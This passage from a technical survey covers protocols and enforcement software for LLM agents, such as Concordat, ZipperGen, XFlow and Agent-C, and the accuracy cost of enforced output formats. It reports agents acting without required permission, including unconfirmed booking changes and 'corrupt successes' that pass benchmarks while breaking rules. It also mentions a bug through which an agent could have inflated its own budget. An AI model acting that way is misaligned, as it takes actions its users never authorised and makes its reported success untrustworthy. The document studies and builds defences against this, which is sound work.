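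Agora avoids most of this by requiring a plain-text document for each format, and some evidence suggests that a written record helps the agents too. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two LLM agents had to invent a code from scratch. Agents with a private notebook coordinated most reliably, scoring 0.867, while those without one got worse as the vocabulary outgrew what they could track in their recent messages. Even the agents with notebooks sometimes misunderstood each other, although the game was very simple.

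Agents could also choose a public format instead of inventing one. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each agent lists the shared contexts it supports, and the two agents lock one before they start. A context serves the same purpose as a 1990s ontology and has a version number. A travel context might require an airport code for the destination, so an agent given "New York" would ask which airport the traveller wants.

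Fleming and colleagues tested the question-asking but not the choice of context. On flight requests that didn't specify an airline, Claude Sonnet got 0% fully right when it had to guess, 67% when it could ask questions in its own words, and 72% when it checked each field and asked about the unresolved ones. Removing the list of eight possible airlines made no difference, since a model can detect that the airline is missing without seeing the options. But on open-ended questions with several possible meanings, removing the list of meanings cut accuracy from 51% to 35%. In both tests, the model's questions were answered by a program that always had the right answer, so the model got more help than most travellers could give.

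Public contexts would eliminate most of the 200 negotiations between the ten agencies and twenty airlines. But someone has to write these contexts and others have to agree to adopt them, as with the old ontologies, and negotiated formats were supposed to avoid that work.

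## The case for fixing the order of steps

Suppose the airline's agent quotes $129 extra for the flight change, which is $9 above the limit, then charges the card while the traveller's agent is still asking the traveller about the excess. Both sides agree on what the $129 covers, but the airline has taken the money without permission.

Schema validation can't prevent this because it checks one message at a time. A2A's task states can't prevent it either, because they show how far the work has progressed but don't limit what the agent does in the meantime. Supporters of the fifth position want software to enforce the order of steps.

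Agents often reach the right result in a way the rules forbid. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients. They reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those they broke at least one rule of procedure, most often by acting without a permission they needed. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases and broke a rule in 36% of them. Some of the 254 runs contained actions that were never allowed, so fixing the order of steps would not have prevented every violation.

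A check of the final result misses procedural violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a successful result that hides such violations a "corrupt success". *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of the 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got full marks.

### Typestate and session types

Programming languages have two established techniques for enforcing rules about order. Typestate, from the 1980s, makes the operations available on an object depend on its state. For example, a typestate checker rejects a program that might read a file after closing it. Session types, from the 1990s, apply the same idea to messages between programs. One program's type might require it to send a date, receive a price and stop. The other program must then receive a date, send a price and stop, so neither waits for a message that the other will never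 send.

Both techniques usually check a program before it runs. Nobody can check a language model that way, so other software has to enforce the model's side of the conversation during the run. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, describes a Python library that does this with a session protocol, a set of states and allowed actions that fixes the order of the steps. Formally, a protocol is

P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

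where S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions, s₀ the starting state and F the set of final states. The function δ takes a state and an action and gives the states that may follow. There can be more than one, because the software may not know how an action turns out until a tool returns its result. If δ has no value for a state and an action, the protocol forbids that action in that state.

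For the flight change, the protocol might look like this, with final states in capitals:

```
             quote               confirm                change_booking
   start ------------> quoted ------------> confirmed ------------------> CHANGED
    | ^                  |                      |
    | |                  | decline              |
    | |                  v                      |
    | |               DECLINED                  |
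    | +-----------------------------------------+
    |          change_booking, but the seat has gone
    | quote, but no seats
    v
 NO_SEATS
```

The traveller's side takes the actions `confirm` and `decline`, and the airline's agent takes the others, including `change_booking`, which also takes the payment. After sending a quote, the airline's agent has no legal action until the traveller's side replies, so it can't charge the traveller before then. If another customer buys the seat after the confirmation, the session goes back to `start`, and the airline's agent must send a new quote and get a new confirmation.

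Sikaroudi's library accepts a protocol only if it meets five conditions. It must have at least one final state, and final states must allow no actions. Every action a state allows must lead somewhere. The agents must be able to reach every state from the start, and from every state they must be able to reach a final one.

The last condition rules out dead ends. Suppose the designer had made a lost seat lead to a new state, `seat_lost`, and forgotten to allow any action there. The agents would be stuck with a confirmation and no booking. The library would reject this protocol and report the faulty state. The condition guarantees only that a way out exists, and the agents may never take it. They could cycle from quote to confirmation to lost seat indefinitely, so the contract also needs a budget.

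Order alone also doesn't tie a confirmation to a price. The airline's agent could quote $129, wait for the confirmation and charge $229. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) list a rule that an action must include the token from the earlier request for confirmation, and that an agent may not use a token twice. If the airline's software stores the price with the token, a confirmation of $129 can't authorise a larger charge or a second one.

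### Withholding tools

In Concordat, a developer writes an agent as a Python class, and each method is a tool. A label on the method gives the state in which the agent may use it and the state that follows. The flight change could look like this:

```python
class FlightChangeAgent(Agent):
    final = {"changed", "declined", "no_seats"}
    budget = Budget(tokens=40_000, tool_calls=12)

    @tool(when="start", then={True: "quoted", False: "no_seats"})
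    def quote(self, new_date: str) -> bool: ...

    @human(when="quoted", approve="confirmed", reject="declined")
    def confirm(self) -> str:
        return f"Pay ${self.extra_usd:.2f} extra, taxes included?"

    @tool(when="confirmed", then={True: "changed", False: "start"})
    def change_booking(self) -> bool: ...
```

On every turn, the library works out which actions are legal and gives the model only those tools. In the state `quoted`, for example, the model doesn't have `change_booking` in its list. If it calls the tool anyway, the library returns an error without running the method. The library also turns off parallel tool calls, because the first call could change the state that the second relies on.

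The shrinking tool list confused a model in the first live run. The model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi then added a note to the prompt explaining that tools become available step by step, and made each result end with the actions now allowed.

The `@human` label marks a step that the model can request but not decide. The application supplies a function that receives the question and returns approve or reject. That function could show the question to a person, or forward it to the traveller's agent and wait for an answer.

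Budgets cover tokens, tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to another, the library splits the first agent's budget between them. If the airline's agent has 40,000 tokens left and gives 10,000 to an agent that searches for seats, it keeps 30,000, so the two can't both spend the same tokens. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have increased its own budget by handing over minus 10,000 tokens. Version 0.0.4 fixed this. The library doesn't include model prices, so the application has to enter dollar costs.

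Developers can also extend an agent that someone else wrote. If another team at the airline added an `instant_change` tool that went straight from `start` to `changed`, the library would reject the new class and show the route that the original requires. The team can add its own steps, but it can't bypass the existing ones or turn a human step into an ordinary tool.

### Customers who push back

Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers played by another language model. An agent passes a task if the database ends up as expected and the customer has received the required information. The airline's policy requires agents to describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it.

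The protocol in the test was simpler than the one for the flight change. It had two main states, `chatting` and `confirmed`. The agent could look things up in both but could change the database only in `confirmed`. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the session to `confirmed`, and any other message moved it back.

The benchmark's customers normally agree at once, and neither the standard agent nor the Concordat agent broke the rule with them. Sikaroudi therefore told the customers to be in a hurry. When the agent first asked for confirmation, the customer refused to say yes and told it to get on with the job. If the agent asked again, the customer said yes, so an agent that followed the policy could still complete every task.

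| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

In one gpt-4.1 task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and responded impatiently when asked to confirm. The standard agent made a new booking that nobody had asked for, then changed the original, and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, got one and made the right change.

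In the first Haiku run, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, but the benchmark still gave full reward in 8 of them because the database ended up as the customer wanted.

The difference in tasks passed could be chance for both models, although a test of this size could miss a real drop of a few percentage points. With Haiku, 13 runs succeeded only with the standard agent. In 11 of them, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person, while the standard agent made the change without getting a yes. Much of the apparent drop therefore came from runs that the standard agent passed by breaking the rule. Sikaroudi then told the Concordat agent to keep asking instead of transferring, and used this version with gpt-4.1. Nobody ran the same model with and without the new instruction, so its effect is unknown.

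Concordat's zero violation counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the software that opens the gate and the software that counts violations use the same test for "yes". The Concordat agent could hardly have scored anything else. The important finding is how often the standard agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer's message before 49 of that agent's unconfirmed changes and found only two that a lenient reader might accept as consent, both similar to "go ahead".

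Searching for the word "yes" is also a poor test of consent. Sikaroudi points out that it would accept "yes, but not that one", and it can also accept an answer to a different question. In *XFlow*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that asked a passenger to confirm a date of birth before changing the name on a booking. The passenger said yes and asked for the name change, and the agent made it. They count this as a violation because the passenger had confirmed the date but not the change. Concordat's test would have allowed the change. A button labelled with the price and the new flight would avoid both problems.

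The experiment covers one airline benchmark and two models, and its customers all push back in the same scripted way. It also involves an agent serving a customer, whereas in the flight example two companies' agents deal with each other and neither company controls the other's tools.

### One protocol for several agents

Suppose a payment service joins the flight change. If the three companies write their parts separately, the parts may not fit together. Multiparty session types address this by starting from the whole conversation. As *CoMPSeT* (2025) explains, a designer writes a global type that describes who sends what to whom, and software derives each participant's local type from it, a step called projection.

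Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, do the same with working programs. In the notation of their system, ZipperGen, the flight change with a payment service might read as follows, leaving aside lost seats and failed payments:

```
act Airline : extra = quote(booking, date)
msg Airline(extra) -> Traveller(extra)
act Traveller : ok = confirm(extra)
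if ok@Traveller then {
  msg Traveller(extra) -> Payments(amount)
  act Payments : receipt = charge(amount)
  msg Payments(receipt) -> Airline(receipt)
  act Airline : itinerary = change_booking(receipt)
  msg Airline(itinerary) -> Traveller(itinerary)
} else {
  act Traveller : itinerary = keep_old_booking()
}
```

ZipperGen turns this into three programs. The payment service's program waits for an amount, charges it and sends a receipt. If the traveller declines, no amount comes, and a simple version of that program would wait forever. The label `ok@Traveller` assigns the decision to the traveller's program, so ZipperGen adds messages from that program to the airline and the payment service with the chosen branch.

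Bollig and colleagues proved that programs derived in this way can't deadlock, so the agents can still finish from any point they reach. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The proof assumes that each model call returns a value of the right type. That value can still be wrong, and a model that never answers can still hold up the other agents.

The proof also assumes that each company runs the program it receives. In *Pact*, Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026) ask why a company would do so. Their language lets a protocol specify where each side makes a choice and what it values, so either side can analyse the protocol as a game before joining. In their example, a seller knows the quality of a book, but the buyer sees only its price. If the buyer naively takes a high price as a sign of quality, the seller charges a high price for any book. An airline's agent could exploit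 a traveller's agent in the same way by quoting a higher price than the seat requires. The session protocol would allow this because quoting, confirming and charging would still happen in order. Pact is at an early stage, and Gopinathan and colleagues have not yet given the language a formal semantics.

When different companies run the two agents, the traveller's software can't remove `change_booking` from the airline's list of tools, but it can withhold something the airline needs, such as an authorisation to pay exactly $129, until the traveller confirms. The workflow above does this by having the traveller's software send the amount to the payment service.

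The companies may also disagree about what happened. Barke and Murali point out that software can turn one run into several different logs, only some of which may satisfy the rule. Suppose the traveller's agent sends its confirmation at 10:00:01, the airline charges the card at 10:00:02 and the confirmation arrives at 10:00:03. The traveller's log shows the confirmation before the charge, but the airline's log shows the charge first. The contract should specify that a confirmation counts only once the airline has received it.

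XFlow avoids this problem by running the whole protocol in one place, which suits agents that belong to one company. An author writes a readable document with stages, named values and rules for moving between stages, and XFlow compiles it into a program. An agent's output starts as a proposal, which other agents can't rely on until software has checked its type and source and, where the protocol requires it, a person has approved it.

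Li and colleagues tested XFlow on τ³-bench, which is related to Sikaroudi's benchmark. They checked each conversation against rules they had extracted from τ³-bench's policies.

| Model and domain | Followed the rules, without XFlow | Followed the rules, with XFlow | Passed, without XFlow | Passed, with XFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, retail | 96.5% | 100.0% | 65.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 91.8% | 100.0% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
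| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | 77.2% | 82.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, retail | 95.6% | 99.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, airline | 87.8% | 93.9% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telecom | 63.7% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where DeepSeek's model without XFlow passed almost every telecom task but broke a rule in more than a third of them. Most of the other gains are small. Six points in the airline domain is about three tasks, if the domain has 50 tasks as in τ-bench. XFlow also left some violations in three of the six rows. It can either block a tool or only remind the model of the missing step, and the model can ignore a reminder.

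Li and colleagues also report how often an agent both passed and followed the rules. In every row, this figure is within a tenth of a point of the product of the two separate rates. That product would be the true joint rate only if passing and following the rules were unrelated, so the separate rates are safer to rely on.

### Approval as a step

A protocol can include a person as easily as an agent. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system that runs engineering simulations, one agent drafts the problem specification and another plans the work. An engineer must approve each agent's output before it goes to the next phase. ZipperGen saves each approval request as a task, so a person can answer it later, for example through Telegram. If the program restarts in the meantime, ZipperGen doesn't send the request again.

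An approval step protects people only if the risky action has to wait for it. In Bollig and colleagues' first example, a planner sends its plan to a human reviewer and to the agent that carries it out. The reviewer and the agent then work at the same time, and the review affects only the final summary. That's fine for a report, but for the flight change it would mean asking the traveller to approve the $129 while the airline was already charging it.

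The person also has to see the real figures. In the code for the flight change, `quote` stores the price and `confirm` displays the stored number. In Sikaroudi's example of a refund agent, the model supplies the amount twice, when it proposes the refund and when it requests approval. Unless the code compares the two amounts, the model could propose one and show the approver another.

### Requests that no protocol foresaw

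The main objection to a fixed order is that it works only for tasks somebody planned. A traveller whose connection has been cancelled may need a hotel, a different airport and a refund for half the ticket, and may change plans halfway through. Li and colleagues accept that fluid or exploratory tasks can be hard to divide into stages. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) describes agents that run workflows a team has built and checked in advance. In its strictest form, such an agent can't immediately serve a request that matches no workflow. Letting it chain workflows helps, but the team may never have checked that combination.

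One answer is to fix the order of only the steps that can do harm. Sikaroudi's airline protocol let the agent look up anything in any order and controlled only changes to the database. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use separate rules instead of a full protocol. One such rule is that an agent must identify a customer before opening their order. Their system, Agent-C, checks each tool call against the rules before the call runs and makes the model try again if the call would break one. The lookup-before-cancellation rule in *Soteria* works on the same principle.

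On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. As with Concordat, the 100% follows from the design. The rise in completed tasks is better evidence that the agents could still do their work with blocking in place, although part of it may come from runs that would otherwise have failed only for breaking a rule.

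Separate rules give agents more freedom than a full protocol but leave more gaps. Barke and Murali imagine an agent that may reply to an email only after reading it. The agent could read the email, leak a password and then reply without breaking the rule. Developers can close this gap by forbidding every action they haven't listed, but this also blocks harmless actions they didn't think of. For the flight change, a reasonable compromise is to allow all searches and forbid any payment or cancellation that the protocol doesn't mention.

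Another answer is to give the agent a way to leave the fixed sequence. An agent in *MarkovSim* can pause from any state when it fails and resume later, and an airline's agent could likewise hand an unusual request to a person. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) puts models at chosen points in an existing workflow, where they can decide where a case goes next when a fixed rule would fit badly. However, an agent can use an easy exit unnecessarily, as the Haiku agent in Sikaroudi's test did with customers who only needed to hear the question again.

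A model can also write the protocol when the request arrives. In ZipperGen, a planning model writes a workflow, and software checks it and derives the agents' programs, with the same guarantee against deadlock. Bollig and colleagues tested six models, with ten runs each, on an arithmetic problem that the planner had to split among three calculators. Three models never wrote a valid workflow in eight attempts. GPT-4.1 wrote one at the first attempt every time, but only six of its ten workflows gave the right answer. The other four mishandled a rule about division by zero. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

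A workflow can be proved free of deadlocks and still omit the confirmation. The airline can guard against this by giving the planner a single `change_booking` action that asks the traveller for approval before it charges the card. The planner can then arrange the hotel, the new airport and the refund in any order, but it can't change the flight without asking.

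## Does requiring a format make an agent worse at its task?

An airline's agent might have to apply three fare rules to work out the charge for changing a ticket, then return it as JSON. The model has to get the sum right while keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field names. If the format makes it get the sum wrong more often, the typed interface introduces errors that validation can't detect, since a wrong charge is still a valid number. Some papers call this loss of accuracy the format tax.

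Researchers have argued since 2024 about how much requiring a format affects an agent's performance. Their results range from gains of several points to losses of more than fifty, partly because "requiring a format" can mean asking for it in the prompt, enforcing it while the model writes, or both.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and software picks one. Under constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens the schema allows next. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. If x is the text so far and t a possible next token, the new probability is

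p′(t | x) = p(t | x) · 1[t fits the schema] / Z

where Z is the total probability of the tokens that fit.

Take a traveller who accepts at most one stop. The traveller's agent is about to fill in `max_stops`, which allows 0, 1 or 2:

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| `1` | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| `0` | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| `2` | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| `one` | 0.20 | 0 |

The invalid word held 0.2 of the probability, so removing it leaves the valid tokens with a total, Z, of 0.8, and the correct token rises from 0.4 to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. But the schema doesn't allow three stops, so if the traveller would accept three, the model has to write a wrong answer.

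The software checks only the next token, which can distort longer answers. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model gives every five-digit binary string the same probability, but the grammar requires any string that starts with 0 to continue with zeros. That leaves 17 strings, 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1, so 00000 should come up one time in 17. It comes up half the time, because the grammar allows either digit at the start and forces four more zeros after a 0. An airline's agent could make the same kind of error with the status codes in the flight schema. If it starts to write "not allowed" for a ticket that can't be changed, `no_seats` may be the only code that fits after the letters "no".

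Enforcing a format also slows generation. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that two eight-billion-parameter models produced 5% to 21% fewer tokens per second with a JSON constraint than without one.

### The first dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared prose answers from five models with answers formatted in three ways: using JSON mode, a setting that makes a model reply in JSON; asking for the format in the prompt; and having the model answer in prose, then convert its answer. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in prose, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also specified the fields. Answering in prose and converting afterwards worked almost as well as prose alone.

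Some of the losses had simple causes. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its `answer` field before its `reason` field, so it answered before reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's score on the maths problems fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when it had to follow a JSON schema, but about 60% of its JSON replies to those problems failed to parse, which may explain most of the drop.

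On classification tasks, however, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better, perhaps because it kept the models to the permitted answers. Stricter formats also didn't always do worse than looser ones. On the maths problems, GPT-4o mini scored 94.6% in prose, 87.0% in JSON mode and 91.7% with a fully enforced schema.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of dottxt, a company that sells structured generation software. The main objection was that the prose and JSON prompts differed. One of the JSON prompts told Llama that it must use "the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. The scoring had also helped the prose answers. Tam and colleagues used a second model to find the answer in each reply, and on one set of replies Llama scored 57% with this method, compared with 35% with a strict text search.

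Kurt then reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Enforcing the format raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on the maths problems, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on a task about shuffled objects. These gains are small, since four points on the 150 last-letter questions is only six answers. Dottxt also had a commercial interest in the result. But the complaint about the prompts was fair. An experiment to measure the effect of enforcement has to keep the prompt the same and change only whether the format is enforced.

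### Asking and enforcing

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compares free-text and formatted answers from ten models, six with publicly available weights and four closed. The tasks were competition maths problems, graduate science questions, logic puzzles and longer pieces of writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The loss from a format is the free-text score minus the score in that format.

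In the open models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the prompt alone produced it. Across all prompts, enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% and barely changed accuracy. So for most of these models, a designer who already asks for JSON loses little more accuracy by enforcing it.

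Some results differ greatly from that average. SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, lost 11.9 points on the maths problems when prompted to answer in JSON and 22.8 when software also enforced the format. GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing with enforced JSON but 59.4 points with enforced XML. Its XML replies were short and sometimes contained a promise to solve the problem instead of a solution. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered enforced JSON but no other enforced format.

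Requiring a format seems to harm performance mainly by cutting the reasoning short. The formatted reply was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and the median reduction across all cases was 162 tokens. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format greatly changed the length of the reply.

The remedy is to let the model reason before it formats its answer. When the open models answered freely and then converted the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened significantly in 2. Thinking, in which a model writes out hidden working before its reply, improved 43 and worsened 11. Thinking also helps models that answer in free text, so it is more useful to compare formatted and free answers with thinking on for both. In 17 of 18 pairings of an open model with a reasoning task, the two were within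 four points of each other. On writing tasks, thinking did not close the gap and sometimes widened it.

Three of the closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no points on average when the prompt asked for a format. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Training may therefore be able to remove this loss, though nobody outside these companies knows what training they used.

### Models near their limits

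Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the closed models did well because the tasks were too easy for them. Fan gave four models 100 of the hardest problems in a competition maths collection. The models either reasoned in ordinary text or filled in a long JSON form with fields for the question, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in text and 88.7% in JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in text but only 52.5% in JSON. With a long prompt that asked for the same details in prose, Haiku scored 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains a small part of Haiku's drop in JSON.

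Most of the rest came from a limit on reply length. Haiku writes long solutions, and 49% of its JSON replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192 it scored 84.0%, which leaves a gap of 4.7 points. A simpler form had a similar effect. In separate runs, Haiku scored 90.3% with a form that had a single reasoning field and 55.3% with the long form. This also explains why Lee and colleagues found that requiring a format did not lower the same model's score, since their forms had only a reasoning field and an answer field.

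GPT-4o mini is stronger evidence for Fan's argument. Its score dropped from 62.3% to 34.3% even though none of its replies hit the limit, and raising the limit made almost no difference. Fan thinks that when a model is working near the edge of its ability, following a complicated format takes up capacity it needs for the task.

The evidence is weaker for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7. On 133 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, it scored 96.2% in text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in text and three only in JSON, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.092). With extended thinking on, it scored 94.7% in JSON. The result for Sonnet is also uncertain. When Fan repeated the test with the long form, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. That may be right, but the claim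 that Sonnet loses nothing then rests on the earlier runs.

The largest losses came from formats that left no room to reason. GPT-4o scored 17% when it could return only an answer and 59% when the format also included a reasoning field. GPT-4o mini scored 60% in ordinary text but 10% when it had to submit its answer as a tool call, because it wrote only the arguments. When the tool was optional, it scored 57%, mostly by not using it. Requiring an agent to reply with a tool call may remove its only chance to reason before filling in the arguments.

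Fan tested instructions, JSON mode and tool calls, but not constrained decoding with a full grammar.

### A proof and its conditions

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and the correct answer consists of T tokens. At each step, the software divides the probability of the next correct token by Z, the total probability of the tokens that fit. The probability of the whole correct answer therefore becomes

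P′(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

No Z is greater than 1, so the correct answer becomes more likely or stays the same. If the three values of Z were 0.8, 1 and 0.9, their product would be 0.72, and an answer with a probability of 0.36 would rise to 0.5. The same rule applies to the binary strings. The string 10110 keeps the 1/32 probability it had without the grammar, because the software removes nothing along its path, whereas its probability given that the output is valid would be 1/17.

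The proof compares answers to the same prompt after the same reasoning, and it assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. It also counts any answer that doesn't fit the format as wrong, and if such answers can be right, enforcing the format can lower accuracy. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.3 to "1", 0.3 to "one" and 0.4 to "2", and a human reader would accept either of the first two. Without enforcement, the model is right 60% of the time. Enforcing a digits-only format removes "one" and raises the probability of "1" to 0.3 / 0.7, so the model is right only 43% of the time. A program that can read only digits would score the unconstrained answers at 30%, so by that measure enforcement raises accuracy from 30% to 43%.

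The guarantee doesn't extend to the reasoning. If the grammar applies from the first token, it can rule out good lines of reasoning along with bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that it could then either help or hurt performance.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the last-letter task, six models reasoned freely, and another model then extracted their answers. Enforcing the answer format raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for plain-text answers and by 1.1 to 2.7 points for JSON answers. Part of the gain came from extra information in the constraint, which required exactly four letters. A flight schema that requires a six-character booking code helps in the same way. They also forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually helped but lowered one model's AIME score by 6.6%.

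Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found a case where enforcing a format did harm even though the format always allowed the right answer. Small models had to choose one of ten tools, or "None" if no tool suited the request. When limited to a one-line answer, the smallest model correctly declined 59.0% of the English requests that no tool suited. When software also restricted its answer to the ten names and "None", it declined only 35.5%. On requests that did need a tool, however, its correct choices rose from 16.5% to 43.0%.

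The likely explanation is the scoring condition. An unconstrained model can decline with "The answer is None", which Lee counts as correct. The constraint rules out "The", and the most likely token still allowed may be the start of a tool's name. Lee's data fit this account, because the amount of probability the constraint removed predicted the damage only when it exceeded about 0.48. So an airline's agent that can choose only from a list of status codes may report `no_seats` more often than it should, even if the list includes a code for "something else".

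### Why one Llama model lost 25 points

Verma's results seem to contradict most of this. Three models answered 200 GSM8K problems in free text, with JSON requested, and with JSON enforced.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON did little harm, but enforcing it lowered Llama's score by 25.3 points. Verma concludes that the performance loss from requiring a format comes from the decoder, whereas Lee and colleagues had attributed it to the prompt.

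Llama's drop doesn't refute the proof if enforcement changed the model's reasoning. When the prompt only asks for JSON, a model can work through the problem in prose and put the JSON at the end. Enforcement from the first token prevents this. If Llama usually began with prose and Qwen with a bracket, the same constraint would lower Llama's score sharply but barely change Qwen's. This is a guess, because Verma's chapter on the test doesn't include the prompt, the schema or any replies. A schema with no room for reasoning is a less likely cause, since Qwen probably couldn't have scored 93.9% without writing out any reasoning.

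Kurt's rerun supports this explanation. On the same maths problems, with a closely related model, enforcement did no harm. In the last-letter task, for which the article gives details, the schema put a reasoning field before the answer and the prompt showed a worked example in exactly that form, so the model had a place to reason and an example of how to use it.

Cut-off replies could also have lowered Llama's score. In Verma's first run, Qwen scored only 27.2% in free text because thinking was on by mistake and its replies hit the length limit before they reached an answer. Verma fixed this but doesn't report how many of Llama's replies were incomplete when JSON was enforced. Another run could help settle the matter by letting Llama reason freely and enforcing JSON only for the final answer. If the score returned to about 80%, the constraint on the reasoning caused the drop.

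The same book also reports a benchmark of function calls, which is closer to the work agents do. Llama-3.1-8B got 55.5% of calls right with or without an enforced schema, and Mistral 7B got 54.5% either way. Both already wrote valid JSON every time, so enforcement had nothing to correct. Enforcement raised Qwen3-8B's valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and its correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. One of these models lost a quarter of its marks on maths under enforcement, but none of them did worse on function calls.

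Enforcing a format can also stop an agent from calling tools. Some open models start a tool call with a special tag that isn't JSON. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that the model can't write this tag if the software permits only JSON. An airline's agent set up this way could return a correctly formatted reply about seats without having been able to search for any. Enforcing the format only on the final reply avoids the problem.

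### Compact notations

JSON repeats its field names in every record, and each quotation mark and bracket can take up tokens. Several newer notations try to reduce this. Three quotes for a flight change look like this in JSON:

```json
[{"date": "2027-05-04", "extra_usd_cents": 12900},
 {"date": "2027-05-05", "extra_usd_cents": 9800},
 {"date": "2027-05-06", "extra_usd_cents": 11500}]
```

In TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation), the names appear once and the values follow as rows:

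```
[3]{date,extra_usd_cents}:
  2027-05-04,12900
  2027-05-05,9800
  2027-05-06,11500
```

TRON (Token Reduced Object Notation) defines each repeated structure once and then lists the values for each instance. This suits long lists of tools with similar parameters.

*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested TOON and TRON in place of JSON on four tool-use benchmarks with four open models, one of which was run with thinking on and off. When the models read the new notation but still wrote their tool calls in JSON, TOON saved 2% to 18% of tokens and TRON saved up to 27%. Accuracy fell by 1 to 9 points with TOON, while with TRON it ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. The 27% saving and the 14-point loss came from the same model, Qwen3-32B without thinking. The paper nevertheless describes TRON as a drop-in replacement for JSON, which is too favorable given the accuracy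 losses.

The effect also depended on the task. When Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, read TOON, its score fell from 89% to 53% on part of one benchmark but rose 13 points on another.

Writing the notations was harder for the models than reading them. For most models, accuracy on requests that needed several tool calls at once fell almost to zero. In longer tasks, a call that failed to parse led to another round of reasoning, which could use more tokens than the notation had saved. Qwen3-32B with thinking used 8% more tokens with TOON than with JSON, and 11% more with TRON. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that the models had difficulty because their training contained a great deal of JSON and very little of the newer notations. They did not test the largest closed models, which may perform better.

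AutoForm, an older prompting method from 2024, avoided this problem by telling models to choose a suitable format other than ordinary prose, such as a list, code or a logical expression. Its developers reported that agents used up to 72.7% fewer tokens to communicate and were still effective. The agents could use formats they already knew, and their messages went to another model, which can understand a message even if a bracket is missing.

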